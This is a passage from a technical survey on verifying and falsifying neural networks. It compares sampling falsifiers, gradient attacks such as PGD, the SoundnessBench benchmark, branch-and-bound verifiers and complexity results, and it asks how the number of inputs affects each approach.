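| φ₃ | 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| φ₂ | 3_9 | 35 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.1 |
| φ₂ | 4_1 | 986 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.08 |
| φ₂ | 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| φ₂ | 3_2 | 18,921 | 5 | 13 | timeout |
| φ₈ | 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| φ₂ | 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| φ₂ | 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 | 33 |

FFN succeeded in all 100 runs on every listed problem except φ₂ on network 1_6, where it succeeded in 96. These networks all have five inputs and the same architecture, yet the number of samples ranges from 1 to almost 70,000. On φ₃ and φ₄, the first sample was enough, so nearly the whole input region must be counterexamples.

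Much of FFN's search is plain uniform sampling. FFN first shrinks the box after 150 samples, and on 19 of the 36 networks listed for φ₂ it needed fewer than that on average. In most of those runs it probably found the counterexample before it shrank the box at all. The shrinking can only have helped on the harder networks, and Das and Mohalik don't report how uniform sampling alone would have done on those.

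The published list also leaves out the hardest cases. It omits seven of the 43 networks that violate φ₂, so FFN failed in at least ten of its 100 runs on each of those seven. φ₇ on network 1_9 is missing too, although FFN found a counterexample there. The average times include only successful runs.

FFN was the fastest of the three tools, or tied for fastest, on 39 of the 43 listed problems. On the easy ones, part of its lead over nnenum may be start-up time. Ladner and colleagues measured 0.9 seconds of overhead for nnenum in the 2026 competition, on different hardware, and many of nnenum's times here are between 0.7 and 1 second, though its 0.1 seconds on φ₈ doesn't fit that explanation. Overhead also can't explain the 50 seconds nnenum took on network 2_9, where FFN took half a second. Running a quick search before a slow proof is now common practice. The verifier NNV, for example, first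 simulates the network on a fixed number of samples and turns to its proof methods only if none of them is a counterexample.

Shrinking a box is one of many ways to learn from failed samples. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) lists simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation, ant-colony optimisation and several other methods that engineers have used to falsify control systems. Some tools instead fit a faster substitute model to the outputs seen so far, search it for counterexamples and refine it whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. This makes most sense when each query requires a long simulation, which is rare for a network of ACAS Xu's size.

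### SobolBox and evenly spread samples

Random samples clump together. Among 100 uniform points in a square, some patches contain several points and others of the same size contain none. A low-discrepancy sequence places its points more evenly, and Das (2026), in *SobolBox*, builds a falsifier on one of these, the Sobol sequence. (This is Sarthak Das, who did not work on FFN.)

The version of SobolBox in the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, reads the bounds on each input from the specification and evaluates the network at Sobol points within those bounds. A standard local optimiser, L-BFGS-B, then starts from the points with extreme outputs and pushes the outputs further up or down. This gives a smallest and a largest value for each output. The theorem prover Z3 checks whether any outputs between those values could break the specification. SobolBox reports "sat" if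 it has found an actual counterexample, "unsat" if the ranges rule one out, and "unknown" otherwise.

The "unsat" answer isn't a proof, because the ranges cover only outputs that the search has reached, and the true range may be wider. In the running example with ten inputs, a few thousand Sobol points will almost certainly all give an output of 0. The local optimiser finds no slope to follow from any of them, so the range found is just 0. Since 0 doesn't exceed 0.3, the answer would be "unsat", although the input (1, …, 1) gives 0.5.

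The same error appears to have happened on a real benchmark. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a closely related tool that draws 20n Latin hypercube samples for n inputs, dividing each input's range into equal slices and placing one sample in each slice. On 50 ACAS Xu problems, it returned 20 "holds", 15 "violated" and 15 "unknown". The "holds" answers include φ₂ on networks 4_1 and 5_1, where BoxRL-NNV drew 100 samples. FFN found counterexamples to both in all 100 runs, after an average of 986 samples on 4_1 and 170 on 5_1. SobolBox itself gave more incorrect answers than any other tool in the 2025 competition.

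Ladner and colleagues describe a more thorough version for 2026. It adds a global particle swarm search, in which many trial points move through the region, guided by the best points found so far, and it looks for counterexamples around each optimum. For benchmarks with binary inputs, it rounds its samples and never reports "unsat".

### What even spacing can and can't guarantee

Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of samples is. For every box inside the region, compare the box's share of the volume with the share of samples that fall in it; the discrepancy is the largest difference. If counterexamples fill a box whose share exceeds the discrepancy, at least one sample must be in it. For N points of a Sobol sequence, the standard bound on the discrepancy is a constant times

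(ln N)ⁿ / N.

With a million samples, and leaving out the constant (which itself depends on n), this gives 0.0002 for two inputs, 0.5 for five and about 250,000 for ten. The last value is uninformative because a discrepancy can't exceed 1. For ten inputs, the formula drops below 1 only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples. It is a worst-case bound, and Sobol points are often much more even than it suggests. But N points, however evenly spread, can easily miss a set whose share is far below 1/N. In the running example with ten inputs, that share is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

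The generators also limit the number of inputs, because each input needs its own column of precomputed numbers. SobolBox uses a table that ends at 21,201 inputs, so it returns "unknown" for anything larger. That excludes DroNet, DAVE and the VGGNet16 specifications that let every pixel vary. According to CNRS's *Implementations of Sobol sequences*, the limits of other programs range from 40 to 65,536 dimensions.

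Sampling can prove a specification if one also knows a limit on how fast the output can change. In the running example, the output never changes by more than the sum of the changes to the inputs. This limit makes it possible to prove the weaker specification that the output is at most 0.5, which is true. One can divide the range of each of the n inputs into n equal parts and sample the centre of every resulting cell. The output is 0 at each centre, and no point in a cell differs from its centre by more than 1/(2n) in any input, so the output can't exceed n × 1/(2n) = 0.5 anywhere. This proof takes nⁿ queries, which is 4 for two inputs, 3,125 for five and 10 billion for ten. The limit on how fast the output can change comes from the weights and can't come from queries alone.

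### Estimating slopes from queries

L-BFGS-B follows slopes, which a falsifier that sees only outputs has to estimate. The most direct method is finite differences. The falsifier evaluates the network at x, changes one input by a small amount h, evaluates the network again, and divides the change in the output by h. Repeating this for each input estimates the gradient, the list of all n slopes, and takes n + 1 queries in total. In the running example, the output at (0.8, 0.8) is 0.1. Raising either input to 0.81 gives 0.11, so both slopes are 1 and the search should raise both inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), all three queries return 0, so both estimated slopes are 0 and the search has no direction to follow.

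Three queries per step is a small number, and so is the six that ACAS Xu needs. DroNet needs 40,001, so a search of 100 steps would take about four million. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of inputs, far more slowly than with uniform sampling on the running example, but the queries are repeated at every step and cover every input, including those that have no effect.

A cheaper estimate moves all inputs at once. Draw a random direction u, with each component from a normal distribution, and compute

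g = [(f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h] · u.

Each estimate g takes two queries, whatever the value of n. If f is linear near x, the expected value of g over random directions is the gradient. But a single estimate is mostly noise, because its squared length averages n + 2 times that of the true gradient. Averaging m independent estimates divides the variance by m, so it takes about n estimates to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. That is more queries than finite differences would need.

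A search can also use the noisy estimates one at a time and take shorter steps. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) proved that, for both smooth and non-smooth functions, such methods usually need at most n times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of inputs. At two queries a step, that is up to about 2n queries for each step of the ordinary method, compared with n + 1 for finite differences. For smooth functions, they also give a faster scheme whose error after k steps is proportional to n²/k², so ten times as many inputs require ten times as many steps to reach the same error.

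Random directions have an advantage over finite differences when few inputs matter. If the output depends on only 10 of 40,000 inputs, random changes to the other 39,990 don't affect it, and the search behaves as if there were only 10 inputs, provided its step length suits that number. Finite differences still need 40,001 queries.

The theorem covers only convex functions, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. The margins of neural networks generally aren't convex. The running example's margin, for instance, is flat except near one corner. Once a search reaches the sloping part, n + 1 queries are enough to find the direction of a counterexample. Reaching that part by uniform sampling takes 2ⁿ · n! queries on average, or 3.7 billion for ten inputs, and no method of estimating slopes reduces that number.

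### Searching fewer directions

One way to reduce the dependence on n is to search a smaller family of inputs. A falsifier for DroNet could divide the 200 by 200 image into blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and change all pixels in a block by the same amount. It would then have 400 numbers to choose instead of 40,000, and would need 401 queries per gradient. Any counterexample it finds also holds for the full network, because it still checks the full image.

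In the running example, suppose a falsifier sets every input to the same value t and draws t uniformly from [0, 1]. Each shortfall is 1 − t, so the point is a counterexample when n(1 − t) is less than 0.2. Counterexamples make up 0.2/n of this line, so the search takes 5n queries on average. For ten inputs, that is 50 queries, compared with 3.5 × 10¹³ for sampling the whole cube.

The gain depends on choosing a family that contains counterexamples. If half of the inputs in the running example entered as 1 − xᵢ instead of xᵢ, the violating set would keep its shape and its share of the cube, but it would move to a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are 0. On the line where all inputs equal t, each pair of one ordinary and one reversed input would have shortfalls of 1 − t and t, which add up to 1. The total could not fall below 0.2, so a search along that line would never find a counterexample.

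## Searching with gradients, and when more inputs make it easier

Estimating DroNet's gradient once by finite differences takes 40,001 queries. Anyone who has the network's file can compute the exact gradient with about as much computation as two queries, because the weights determine how each intermediate value depends on the ones before it. Gradient searches use the gradient to change all inputs at once. On some problems, they find counterexamples more easily as the number of inputs grows, whereas uniform sampling finds them less easily.

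### All the slopes from one backward pass

A network computes its output through a chain of simple operations. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call such a chain a computation graph and give the toy example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which doubles the input, subtracts 1, applies the ReLU and adds 3. At x = 2 the successive values are 4, 3, 3 and 6. A backward pass goes through these operations in reverse and multiplies their slopes. Adding 3 has slope 1, the ReLU has slope 1 because its input is positive, subtracting 1 has slope 1 and doubling has slope 2, so the output rises by 2 per unit of x.

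The same procedure handles many inputs together. In a layer with n inputs and m neurons, a query multiplies each of the m × n weights once by an input value. The backward pass multiplies each weight once by the slope arriving from the layer above and adds up the products for each input. A query and a backward pass therefore take about the same number of multiplications, so computing the whole gradient takes roughly as much computation as two queries, whether there are 5 inputs or 40,000. It also takes some memory to store the intermediate values.

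Each query may still get slower, since the time it takes depends on the size of the network. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and only 250 of them connect to the five inputs. With 5,000 inputs and the same hidden layers, it would have about 263,000 weights, so a gradient would take 20 times as long for 1,000 times as many inputs. Finite differences would need 5,001 of these slower queries, compared with six for the original network.

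### PGD and its relatives

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the input region and repeats one update. For a box-shaped region and a violation margin h, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇h(xₜ))).

Here ∇h is the gradient, α is the step size, and sign replaces each slope with 1, −1 or 0. The clip is the "projection" in the name, and it moves any input that has left its range back to the nearest bound. The search stops when the margin becomes negative. If the margin is still not negative after a set number of steps, the search restarts from another random point.

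The step needs only the sign of each slope because a box limits each input separately. The largest decrease that the slopes predict therefore comes from moving every input by the full amount, however small its slope. If the specification limits the Euclidean distance instead, the best direction is the gradient itself, and PGD uses that.

In the running example with n = 2 and α = 0.1, suppose the search starts at (0.8, 0.8). The margin there is 0.2 and its slope in each input is −1, so the first step goes to (0.9, 0.9), where the margin is 0. The second step goes to (1, 1), which is a counterexample.

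The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step from the reference input, as large as the specification allows. With an allowance of 0.2, it would move from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1). The basic iterative method (BIM) takes small steps like PGD, but starts at the reference input instead of a random point, so restarting it would repeat the same run.

DeepFool looks for a small change rather than one within a fixed allowance. It treats the margin as linear around the current point and moves to the nearest place where that linear function reaches zero:

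xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − h(xₜ) · ∇h(xₜ) / ‖∇h(xₜ)‖².

From (0.8, 0.8) this gives (0.9, 0.9), exactly on the boundary. The specification still holds there, so implementations go slightly further. A classifier has one boundary for each wrong class, and DeepFool moves toward the one that appears nearest.

The total computation in a PGD search is the computation for one gradient times the number of steps per run times the number of runs. The number of steps needn't grow with n. If every input has a range of width 1 and α is 0.01, then 100 steps can take any point to any corner because all the inputs move at once, though a winding path takes more steps.

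PGD needs 1/q runs on average to find a counterexample, where q is the share of starting points from which it reaches one. The same formula applies to uniform sampling, with q as the share of points that are counterexamples. PGD has a larger q because it can also succeed from points that slope down towards a counterexample. As the number of inputs grows, q can become tiny or stay at 1.

### Why a linear margin gets easier to break

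Suppose the margin is linear,

h(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

every weight is either 1/√n or −1/√n, and the margin at the reference input is 1. The specification lets each input move by up to ε. A sign step moves every input by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Each input contributes a decrease of ε/√n, and n of them together contribute

n × ε/√n = ε√n.

The margin reaches 0 when ε is 1/√n, and any larger ε gives a counterexample in one step. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, this threshold is less than 4% of each pixel's range.

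Random changes within the same box mostly cancel. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial noise as distinctive because its effects add up across the inputs. If each input changes by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the total effect is ε/√3 for any n. At ε = 1/√n, only one corner of the box reaches the boundary. The last column of the table uses twice this ε, so that a sign step takes the margin from 1 to −1, and gives the share of the box where uniform sampling would find a counterexample.

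| Inputs n | ε at which a sign step reaches the boundary | Violating share of the box when ε is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 2.5% |
| 784 | 0.036 | less than 10⁻¹²⁷ |
| 30,000 | 0.006 | less than 10⁻⁴⁸⁸⁵ |

With 784 inputs, a random change would have to land 24 standard deviations from its average to reach the counterexample. Increasing n therefore makes the counterexample easier to find by gradient but practically impossible to find by sampling.

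The result depends on how fast the weights shrink as n grows. If they had magnitude 1/n, the sign step would lower the margin by ε for every n, and extra inputs wouldn't help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that 1/√n is typical because developers usually draw a neuron's initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier left out this shrinkage and predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

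The number of inputs that may vary matters as well as the total number. If a specification lets only m of the n inputs vary, the sign step lowers the margin by εm/√n. With 30,000 inputs, ε has to be about 0.017 if 10,000 of them may vary, but 1.7 if only 100 may, which is more than the whole range of a pixel. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes experiments on this distinction, in which attacks on images of 150,528 numbers had to stay within a fixed subspace.

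### From one neuron to whole networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with random initial weights, the individual slopes shrink like 1/√n, so the sum of their absolute values grows like √n. The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero and the usual variance and are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights. It doesn't cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Training also changes the weights, so the assumptions about them stop holding.

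They therefore also tested trained networks, using the 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which they enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. For each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. The number of inputs grows 64-fold, from 3,072 to 196,608, so the theory predicts an 8-fold increase in the summed slopes. After ordinary training, the sums grew in line with √n. PGD attacks that could change each input by up to 0.08% of its range succeeded more often on the larger images, although accuracy on unaltered images didn't depend on size.

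The enlarged images contain no new information, so a network could average each block of copied pixels, do whatever the small network does, and be exactly as hard to attack. Ordinary training doesn't find that solution, but adversarial training, in which the network also learns from examples that an attack has altered, comes close. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied it more strongly, vulnerability depended less on n, until the dependence disappeared at about the strength where accuracy began to suffer. Whether extra inputs help a gradient search therefore depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

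Other researchers attribute the effect to the data. Their proofs assume that examples spread fairly evenly over all the input dimensions, which makes robust classification harder as n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs don't fit this assumption, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution. In a second experiment, they compared real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels with shrunken versions. Vulnerability again depended on the number of inputs, but this time adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

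A large sum of slopes guarantees a counterexample only if the slopes stay roughly the same over the distance the search has to travel. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove this for networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ · x)],

where k is the number of neurons, ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, and the weight vectors wⱼ are random with a length of about 1. The input has length √n. With high probability, the output is then no larger than a constant and the gradient's length is at least a constant. For a smooth ψ, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The function is therefore almost linear over short distances, and one step of constant length along the gradient flips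 the sign of the output. Relative to the input, that step has a length of order 1/√n, as in the linear case.

For ReLU networks, the proof requires somewhat more neurons than inputs, but fewer than exponentially many. Daniely and Schacham had already covered networks with far fewer neurons than inputs, using several gradient steps. Networks with about as many neurons as inputs remained open, as did exponentially wide ones. Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for ReLU networks, their proof would work with a single direction that doesn't depend on the input.

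An experiment tested the theory on 10,000 random cases for each combination of n and k. With more than 50 inputs and more than 50 neurons, a gradient step flipped the output's sign every time. But the step could be up to 20 times the gradient, whose length is about 0.7 in these ReLU networks. The input could therefore move by about 14, which is twice the length of an input with n = 50. The average step needed is more informative, because it stayed about the same as n grew, while the input's length increases with √n.

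*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the proof to any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions. The guarantee weakens with depth because the constant in front of 1/√n grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the depth increases as a polynomial in n, a random network computes almost the same output everywhere, so there are no counterexamples to find.

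All these proofs are for networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Training can make a single step insufficient. Bubeck and colleagues recount that networks trained on one-step attacks became somewhat resistant to them but still failed against attacks with several steps. This is a good reason to use multi-step PGD rather than one-step FGSM, even though FGSM is enough for a linear network.

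### Where the gradient is zero

Gradient search can do very badly, as the running example shows. In the flat part of the cube every slope is 0, and the sign of 0 is 0, so PGD never leaves a starting point there, no matter how many steps it takes. To reach the sloping part, it needs as many starts as uniform sampling needs queries, which is 3.7 billion on average for ten inputs.

Searching with gradients is still much faster than sampling until a counterexample turns up. If a computer runs a million queries a second and computing a gradient takes as long as two queries, a search over ten inputs takes about two hours instead of 410 days. For 20 inputs, though, the expected time is 160 billion years.

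The problem goes away if we minimise 0.3 − z instead of 0.3 − f(x), where z = x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 0.5) is the value before the ReLU. The counterexamples are the same, since z exceeds 0.3 exactly when f(x) does, but the slope with respect to each input is now −1 everywhere. PGD with a step size of 0.1 therefore reaches the all-ones corner from any starting point in at most ten steps, whether the network has ten inputs or 30,000.

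The number of steps no longer depends on n, but unlike in the linear case above, extra inputs don't make this specification easier to break. The new margin at the centre of the cube is n/2 − 0.2, which grows with n. A sign step of size ε lowers it by nε, so a counterexample needs ε to exceed 0.5 − 0.2/n, which is 0.46 for five inputs and 0.498 for 100. The √n advantage appears only if the margin at the reference input stays about the same size as n increases.

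The repair is simple because the network has just one ReLU, at the very end. Removing ReLUs from the middle of a deep network would change which inputs are counterexamples. A search can instead leave the network unchanged for queries and give inactive neurons a small slope in the backward pass only. The resulting direction is approximate, but the search still checks every candidate on the true network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues similarly reconstructed approximate gradients to break the leading classifier defences that rely on hiding gradients. Wide networks rarely have the problem in such an extreme form, because some neurons are usually active at any input and carry slopes back to it.

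A nonzero slope can still lead the search away from a counterexample. If we subtract 0.01 × (x₁ + … + xₙ) from the running example's output for n = 10, the all-ones corner is still a counterexample, with an output of 0.4. But in the region that used to be flat, the output now rises as the inputs fall. PGD on the ordinary margin therefore ends at the all-zeros corner, where the margin is 0.3, from all but one in 3.7 billion starting points. Li and colleagues say more generally that gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not necessarily the best overall.

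### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

A failed PGD search is weak evidence that a verifier's proof is correct. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on which no tool had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find.

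The networks sort random points into two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 points from [−1, 1]ⁿ and gave them random labels. Each point is the centre of a box in which every input may move by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the boxes, they picked a random location near a corner for a counterexample, with every input between 98% and 100% of ε away from the centre. The other ten boxes have no planted counterexample, so that a tool's developers can't assume that every specification fails.

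The training then minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the average over the planted points of

max(0, score(correct class) − score(wrong class) + 0.01),

which is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The second is an ordinary classification loss on inputs that PGD finds around all 20 centres, which pushes the network to classify the rest of each box correctly. These aims conflict, and fixing the network against one attack tends to undo its resistance to earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. When they kept only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden. The small target of 0.01 matters as well, because a larger lead makes the planted point easier to find. It is still 100 times the tolerance of 0.0001 that Ladner and colleagues allow on outputs for rounding differences.

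After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every box with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, or up to five million gradients, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that survived all of this. The 26 networks contained 260 planted points, and 206 remained hidden. Adding up the published results by input size gives:

| Inputs n | Networks | Planted | Hidden | Share hidden |
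|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 25 | 11 | 110 | 83 | 75% |
| 75 | 11 | 110 | 92 | 84% |

The networks with 25 and 75 inputs use the same architectures and box widths, so those two rows are reasonably comparable, and the difference between them is small. Even with ten inputs, a search that computes five million gradients can fail if the network was trained to hide its counterexamples. The shares provide little evidence about networks that weren't trained this way.

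The counterexamples occupy very little space. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, changing each input by an average of 0.00026 was enough to restore the correct class. A cube extending that far in each direction from a planted point fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The violating region may be larger, since 0.00026 is only the distance to the nearest correct input. But a gradient search still has to start where the slope leads towards that region, and the adversarial training removes such slopes wherever PGD finds them.

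Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on the networks, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs of specifications that the planted counterexamples violate. Their false proofs all involved networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of values with their averages. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds without warning when the patches overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples on three other networks. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with an external solver, but the cause is still unknown. The benchmark exposed no false proofs from PyRAT or from Marabou's 2024 version.

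The planted counterexamples are "hidden" only from particular attacks. On one of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN found more than half of them in each of five runs with different random seeds. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the PGD search that the tool uses to look for counterexamples. A new attack might find more of them, and Zhou and colleagues would then retrain the networks against it.

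The benchmark can also miss errors in a verifier. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues modified two of the tools to shrink their input ranges and intermediate bounds towards the values at the centre of the box. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only when the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool, so a verifier whose bounds were 10% too narrow would have passed.

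## How verifiers search, and what each added input costs them

A gradient describes the network only near a single point, so it can't guide a search that starts where the output is flat. A verifier instead computes bounds on the output that hold for every input in a region. If those bounds satisfy the specification, they prove that it holds throughout the region. If they don't, the verifier can often use the calculation to choose an input to test.

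### Bounding a region

The simplest way to get such limits is to pass a range for each value through the network. In the running example, the value before the ReLU lies between −(n − 0.5) and 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. This limit is above 0.3, so it doesn't prove the specification. The limit came from setting every input to 1, so the verifier can test (1, …, 1), which is a real counterexample.

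This takes about n additions and one query for a network with n inputs, whether n is 2 or 30,000. With ten inputs, uniform sampling needs 3.5 × 10¹³ queries on average and PGD needs 3.7 billion starts.

Interval bounds don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron does the same thing in the opposite corner, outputting 0.5 when all inputs are 0, and we sum the two outputs. Interval bounds allow 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the neurons are never active together, so the true maximum is 0.5.

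Linear bounds preserve the dependence. If a neuron's value z before the ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the running example, this limits the neuron's output to at most half the average input, and the mirror-image neuron's output to at most half the average shortfall. An input and its shortfall add up to 1, so the two outputs add up to at most 0.5 for any n.

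Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN computes such bounds by working backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The verifier also needs a range of values for every neuron, and the tightest way to get one is a separate backward pass for that neuron, so the total time depends heavily on the number of neurons.

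A linear bound can have a useful slope even where the network is flat. In the earlier variant with ten inputs, which subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the inputs, PGD goes to the wrong corner from nearly every starting point. The linear bound on that output is 0.4 times the average input, which is largest at (1, …, 1), where the network also outputs 0.4.

### Spurious counterexamples and splitting

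The running example is too easy to show what happens when bounds fail. Consider instead a network that computes the average z of its n inputs and outputs

4 · ReLU(z − 0.5) − 8 · ReLU(z − 0.75).

The output is 0 until the average of the inputs reaches 0.5, climbs to 1 at 0.75, and falls back to 0 when all inputs are 1. The specification that the output is at most 1.2 is therefore true.

The first term is at most 2z, by the same straight-line bound. The second term is never positive, so the simplest upper bound on the whole output is also 2z. This bound equals 2 at (1, …, 1), but querying the network there returns 0. The point violates the specification only in the verifier's approximation, so it is a spurious counterexample.

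A verifier can first try better lines. For any α between 0 and 1, the line α(z − 0.75) never rises above ReLU(z − 0.75). The α in α,β-CROWN refers to choosing these slopes well. The best choice here, α = 0.25, lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5, which is still too high.

Branch and bound then splits the problem into parts, bounds each part and discards those where it can prove the specification holds. It tests the candidate counterexample from each remaining part and splits that part again if the candidate is spurious. It stops when it finds a real counterexample or has no parts left.

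A verifier can split by neuron, here at z = 0.5. When z ≤ 0.5, the first neuron is off and the output is at most 0. When z ≥ 0.5, the first neuron equals z − 0.5 exactly, and α = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 4(z − 0.5) − 4(z − 0.75) = 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, so two parts are enough for any number of inputs.

The other way is to halve the range of an input. Halving the range of one of 30 inputs narrows the range of the average by only 1/60, so the bounds hardly improve. Halving every input's range once does give a proof, but it creates 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for n = 5 and over a billion for n = 30. Discarding boxes as soon as their bounds suffice reduces this to about a dozen for n = 5 and about 2 million for n = 30, which is still exponential growth.

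Splitting on a first-layer neuron also cuts the input region, but along a slanted plane, here x₁ + … + xₙ = n/2. A verifier could cut along any plane, not only those defined by neurons, and add the matching inequality to each half.

Neuron splitting also takes exponential time in the worst case. A network with K neurons has up to 2ᴷ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Once every neuron is fixed, the problem is linear and any remaining counterexample is real, so the procedure always finishes in principle. In practice, only neurons that can be either on or off within the region need splitting. Extra inputs can increase the number of these neurons by widening the neurons' ranges. With n inputs, weights of ±1/√n and every input free to move by ε, a first-layer neuron's value can move by up to ε√n. These small changes adding up across inputs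 helps a gradient search find a counterexample, but it also leaves more neurons undecided and makes a proof harder.

Verifiers mostly split inputs when a network has few inputs, and neurons when it has many. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, tested neuron splitting on image classifiers and left out ACAS Xu because halving inputs works well there. The control problems that Li and colleagues describe also suit input splitting, since a controller often takes only a few state variables as input. The functions to be bounded may also contain sines and products, which have no on and off states to split.

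The number of splits also depends on which input the verifier halves. A simple rule is to halve the input with the widest range. α,β-CROWN usually uses a rule that multiplies each range's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then halves the input with the largest product. If 998 of 1,000 inputs have no effect on the output, their coefficients are zero, so this rule never splits them, while the simple rule would halve all of them in turn.

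### What complexity theory says about the number of inputs

Deciding whether a specification has a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions. An algorithm that always did this in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

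Katz and colleagues proved this by translating logical formulas into networks, with one input for each true-or-false variable. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for specifications of the same form as the one in the running example, where a network with one hidden layer must keep a single output at or below a constant throughout a box. These proofs need networks with more and more inputs, so they don't establish whether the problem stays hard when the number of inputs is fixed.

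Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, answered this for two architectures. The first is a network with one hidden layer. Each of its N neurons switches on or off across a plane in input space, and between these planes the network is linear, so an algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. With n inputs, the number of regions is at most

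C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N.

| Inputs n | Regions with 100 neurons | Regions with 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 20,101 |
| 5 | 79 million | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁵⁹ |

Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 4 with two inputs and by about 1,200 with ten. For any fixed number of inputs n, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, but n appears in the exponent.

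The second architecture is the two-level lattice network, which takes minima and then maxima of N linear functions. Its time bound contains N²ⁿ⁺³, where n is the number of inputs, so each added input multiplies the bound by roughly N². Ferlez and Shoukry caution that what "polynomial in the size of the network" means in practice depends on how large the network has to be. A deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces for its number of neurons, and a lattice network that computes the same function would need exponentially more neurons. Rewriting a hard network in an easily verified form may therefore make it so large that it is still hard to verify.

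A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a time where the parameter affects only a separate factor, as in 2ⁿ × size, where n is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and a size of 1,000, that would be about a million steps, compared with 10³⁰ for sizeⁿ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm, even for networks with one hidden layer. More precisely, verifying networks with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. Most researchers believe that W[h]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, and the W classes get harder as h increases.

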